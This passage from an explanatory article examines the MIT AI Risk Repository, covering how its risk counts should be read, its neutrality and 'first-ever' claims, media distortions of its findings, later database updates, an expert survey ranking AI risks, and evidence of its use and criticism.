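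The number of entries on a subject also does not indicate how likely or serious the harm is. It partly reflects how finely an author divides the subject, since an author who lists five kinds of offensive output adds five rows. Toxic content makes up 6% of the risks but appears in 34% of the documents, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 5% but appear in 54%. The coders also had to choose a single subdomain for each risk, even for AI-generated disinformation, which fits under both misinformation and misuse.

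The counts measure attention, and Slattery told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the database showed some AI risks getting more attention than others. This is the attention of a particular group of authors, who wrote in English. All but four of the documents appeared after 2020, and most of the documents that named a type of AI were about language models or other generative systems. Apart from Google DeepMind and ByteDance, the most influential AI companies contributed almost nothing.

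### The claim of neutrality

Slattery told CDO Magazine that the team wanted a "neutral and comprehensive database" (*MIT Researchers Release Public Repository of AI Risks*, 2024). Slattery defined "neutral" narrowly, as taking "everything as presented" and being transparent about it. The claim is reasonable by that definition, since a reader can check each row against its source. The team also declined to rank the risks and warned that including a risk did not mean endorsing it.

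No such database could be neutral in the ordinary sense. The team decided which documents to include, which two classifications to start from, and where to put risks that fitted in several places. Copying the sources faithfully also preserves their omissions and biases. Slattery and colleagues largely concede this. They describe their findings as the product of "a particular lens", acknowledge that using one extractor and one coder for each risk allows errors and subjective bias, and say they may have missed risks that their sources missed. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* also reported the researchers' own bias as a limit of the work. The team's main remedy was to publish the data with a form that anyone could use to suggest corrections and missing documents. Slattery told CDO Magazine that the team was not claiming that "everything we've done is going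 to be perfect".

Slattery and colleagues state that the database does not record how likely a risk is, how severe it would be, or how it interacts with other risks. During the third round of work on the Causal Taxonomy, an expert had suggested recording severity and probability because policymakers would want this information. The team left this for later, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has since used a separate survey to ask experts which risks they expect to cause the most severe harm.

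## The launch of 14 August 2024 and what followed

On 14 August 2024 the team released the paper, the database as a spreadsheet, a website, a video on how to use the spreadsheet, and a feedback form, all for free. Slattery and colleagues opened their long paper with a reading guide: two minutes for a plain-language summary, ten minutes to add the main findings, and separate routes for policymakers, auditors and researchers.

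A week later, Slattery told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that over 35,000 people had used the website and over 6,000 had watched the video. These are the project's own counts, and they presumably include people who read only the front page, so they measure interest more than use.

### Filtering the spreadsheet

To use the full database, people made their own copy in Google Sheets or OneDrive and filtered it by column. Slattery and colleagues give the example of someone interested in discrimination and toxicity, who can select that domain to hide all other rows. Filtering by intent then separates deliberate discrimination from accidental discrimination. Filtering by timing could separate sources on the risk of training a system on toxic content from those on the risk of a finished system showing such content to users.

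The website also had three search boxes for people who did not want to copy the database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks from Artificial Intelligence?*, the first looked for exact text in the risk descriptions, and the suggested search was "privacy". That search would miss a description that mentions only "personal data", which is the vocabulary problem the team wanted to solve. Filtering by subdomain avoids it because the coders had already put both kinds of description under the same heading. A copy does not receive new entries, so one made in August 2024 still has 777 rows.

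### How the findings changed in the retelling

MIT Technology Review's *A new public database lists all the ways AI could go wrong* (2024) came out on the day of the release. VentureBeat and TechCrunch also covered it. MIT News summarised TechCrunch's article as describing "over 70 AI risks", which is a tenth of the real number and probably a slip. Other changes altered the meaning of the findings, and some began at MIT.

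The paper states that 51% of the risks "were presented as caused by AI systems", which describes how the source documents were worded rather than what causes the risks. MIT CSAIL kept this distinction in its announcement, writing that the risks "were attributed to" AI systems. Slattery, however, made a claim about the causes themselves when he said in his interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that most of the risks "were caused by AI systems rather than humans".

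Slattery also said that 65% of the risks "were found after" deployment, whereas the paper says they occur after deployment. The database classifies risks by when they occur and doesn't record when anyone noticed them. If a researcher in 2016 predicted a harm that could happen only once people were using a system, the coders would have classed it as post-deployment. Boing Boing's *MIT's AI risk database exposes 700 ways AI could ruin your life* (2024), which linked to the MIT Technology Review article, said that "just 10% of the risks studied were spotted before deployment". A reader would conclude from this that developers had failed to notice nine in ten of the dangers until the public was exposed to them.

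The broadest of the 43 documents covers 16 of the 23 subdomains, or 70%, and MIT CSAIL announced that even the most thorough framework "overlooks approximately 30% of the risks". That treats missing subdomains as an equal share of missing risks, but subdomains differ greatly in size. By the paper's percentages, the seven smallest hold about 12% of the classified entries and the seven largest about 50%, so a framework that lacks seven subdomains could lack subjects that account for anywhere between those shares. It could also touch on a subdomain but omit most of the risks in it. ITPro went further and reported that studies of AI's dangers "are failing to consider all aspects of risk", although many of the documents were never meant to cover them all.

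The same danger often appears in several rows of the repository, so ETCentric's *MIT's AI Risk Assessment Database Debuts with 700 Threats* (2024) was wrong to describe the entries as "unique risks".

### The claim to be first

MIT CSAIL called the release "the first-ever AI Risk Repository". Two weeks later, ANSA shortened the claim in its headline, *MIT classifies 700 risks linked to AI, first database* (2024). Slattery and colleagues claim much less in the paper, where they write that they know of no earlier rigorous attempt to extract the contents of AI risk frameworks into a public, comprehensive, extensible and categorized database.

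The narrower claim is more consistent with the earlier collections. The AI Incident Database is older, but it records events. Several of the 43 documents had already combined other people's lists, but they were papers and didn't give each risk its own row and page number. The closest precedent may be *AI risk categorization decoded*, which Zeng and colleagues posted in June 2024, two months before the launch. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which added the paper to the repository that December, says it has more than 300 categories of risk. Zeng and colleagues took them from government regulations and the policies of 16 AI developers, whereas the MIT team worked from published classifications.

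Another public database of AI risk resources, hosted on Airtable, was announced by its creator on the Effective Altruism Forum. The announcement mentions the recent closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so it dates from after April 2024, but it may have come before or after the MIT launch. Either way, the database would not contradict the paper's claim, because it collects articles about AI risk and does not break them down into individual risks.

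"First-ever" is therefore too strong unless it refers only to the name. The paper's version of the claim is defensible, though it has so many qualifications that few other databases could meet them all. In the summary, introduction and conclusions of the 2026 journal version, Slattery and colleagues no longer claim to be first, and write only that they "sought to" build such a database.

### Keeping the database alive

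In a remark to TechCrunch that MIT News reproduced, Slattery said that anyone could copy the database and that it would be "kept up to date over time". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions. The last column of the table gives the totals the project has published elsewhere.

| Version | Frameworks added | Frameworks in total | Risks added, as announced | Risks in total |
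|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 43 | about 770 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 56 | about 300 | over 1,000 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 65 | about 600 | over 1,600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 74 | about 200 | 1,725 |

In December 2024 the MIT AI Risk Initiative said that it intended to publish an update every quarter in 2025, but it published only two. It partly met its "stretch goal" of adding or removing categories of risk by adding a 24th subdomain for multi-agent risks. These arise when several AI systems interact, for example by colluding or by passing a failure from one to the next. The subdomain was probably added in April 2025, since the project still counted 23 subdomains in December 2024 and mentions 24 in its description of the 65-framework version.

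The updates are less systematic than the original review. Slattery and colleagues have not reported repeating the database search of April 2024. They have relied on recommendations, including those sent through the public form. Between May 2024 and March 2025 they received 44 and accepted 22. Between March and December 2025 they received 78 and accepted nine. The team records its decisions in the spreadsheet, so anyone can see what it rejected, but a document that nobody recommends is unlikely to be added. The newer part of the database is therefore a poorer guide to which subjects researchers are neglecting.

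The additions brought in more official documents, including China's AI Safety Governance Framework and a profile of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two of the December 2025 additions derive their categories from reported incidents, one from 499 and the other from 135.

The overall findings changed little. The average document now covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. The share of risks attributed to AI systems fell from 51% to 42%, while the share under "other" rose from 15% to 21%. The new documents may explain this shift, but so may the new definition of "other", which now explicitly includes risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting.

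MIT's pages give different sizes for the database. The December 2025 announcement gives "over 1,700" risks near the top and "over 1,600 risks extracted from 65 published frameworks" near the bottom. The lower figures belong to the April 2025 version and seem to have stayed in a standard description that nobody updated. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still uses them on its "About Us" page, while its *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has the current ones. The announced addition of "about 200" risks must also be too high unless the team removed some, because going from over 1,600 to 1,725 leaves room for fewer than 125 new entries.

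The article by Slattery and colleagues appeared in *Patterns*, a Cell Press journal. In an entry dated 30 March 2026, MIT FutureTech instead lists it as published in ScienceDirect, a website that hosts many journals.

### The study that needed a checklist

At the launch, MIT CSAIL said that experts would next rank the risks. The team would then read public documents from influential AI developers and large companies to see whether they were responding to the risks in proportion to the experts' concern, and how industries differed. The team had originally wanted a checklist for this research.

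The second step is now called the Organizational AI Risk Review. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists it among several connected projects and describes it as an assessment of how organisations are responding to AI risks. The other projects include the AI Incident Tracker, a map of AI laws and governance documents made with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a survey of emerging risks. The programme started with the repository and uses much of its vocabulary.

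Outside MIT, Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained a disclosure that Jaworski classed as substantive. Only seven of all the reports disclosed an actual harm. Jaworski checked the method against 474 passages labelled by people and found that it caught most of the relevant ones but agreed only moderately with the human labels, so the large gap between mentioning and explaining is more reliable than the exact percentages. The gap also suggests a difficulty for the MIT team, because a checklist can show that a company has named a risk without showing that the company is doing anything about it.

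### Asking experts what matters most

The launch database had no ratings of severity or likelihood. Saeri, Graham and colleagues supplied some in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which they surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and may then change their answers.

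For each of the 24 subdomains, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and for one in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

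Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities had the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, had the same severity score and a 16.6% chance. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and false information were also in the top five. The estimates were lower with pragmatic measures, but five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

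The experts' ranking is very different from a ranking by how often researchers mention each risk. The experts put competitive dynamics near the top, although it made up 1% of the entries in the launch database and appeared in 12% of the documents. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents but did not make the experts' top five.

The probabilities deserve more caution than the ranking. A loss of $100 billion is far easier to imagine than a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Surprisingly, every risk, including exposure to toxic content, kept a chance of catastrophe above 5%, perhaps partly because people who have to divide probability among five categories tend to leave some in each. The estimates also cannot be combined into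 an overall chance of catastrophe. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but these risks overlap, and an AI-assisted bioweapon would count under two of them.

Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that 10% is only a reference level. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary, is less careful. It states in one headline that 18 of the risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes" and attributes the estimate to experts only in the text below. The words "presented as" had been dropped in a similar way in 2024.

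The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. The results include finance among the three most vulnerable sectors.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also rates the severity of harm that has already occurred. According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, its incident tracker uses a language model to score each reported incident on 13 kinds of harm. These scores have a firmer factual basis than forecasts, but they depend on which incidents people report and leave out harms that build up gradually, such as job losses.

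### Use and criticism

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 370,000 website users, more than 360 citations, and over 50 presentations and similar engagements. It counts among them citations in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report and talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It does not separate the repository from its other projects in these totals.

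It also publishes six testimonials. Geoffrey Schaefer of the defence contractor Leidos calls the repository a "one-stop shop" for understanding AI risk. The most specific testimonial comes from Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. He says the repository gave the company a starting point for its own risk taxonomy. This is a documented commercial use, but Eisenberg is not independent of the project, since he gave the team feedback on the repository and co-authored the prioritisation study. Madhu Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, who also gave a testimonial, co-authored that study too.

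Independent evidence of use is more limited. PromptRiskDB and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* both use the repository for reference data, as its makers intended. Slattery was cautious about wider use, telling the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy at the launch that the repository would "need some modification before it is useful for most audiences".

The main published criticism, made in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, is that an auditor needs more than a list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since partly answered this. Its *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a second database, of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, sorted by who should carry them out, at what stage and against which risk. This helps someone who already knows that a system poses a risk, but it doesn't help an auditor find out whether a system poses one. Slattery and colleagues also say they have not yet tested whether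 people outside the team can reliably sort new risks into the repository's categories.

In August 2024, Boing Boing questioned whether any Silicon Valley startup would consult the list before releasing a product. Slattery hoped that developers would, and gave the example of a company that reads about security vulnerabilities and hires people to attack its system before customers use it. Credo AI, which advises on AI governance, has used the repository, but this does not show that any developer has changed a product because of it.
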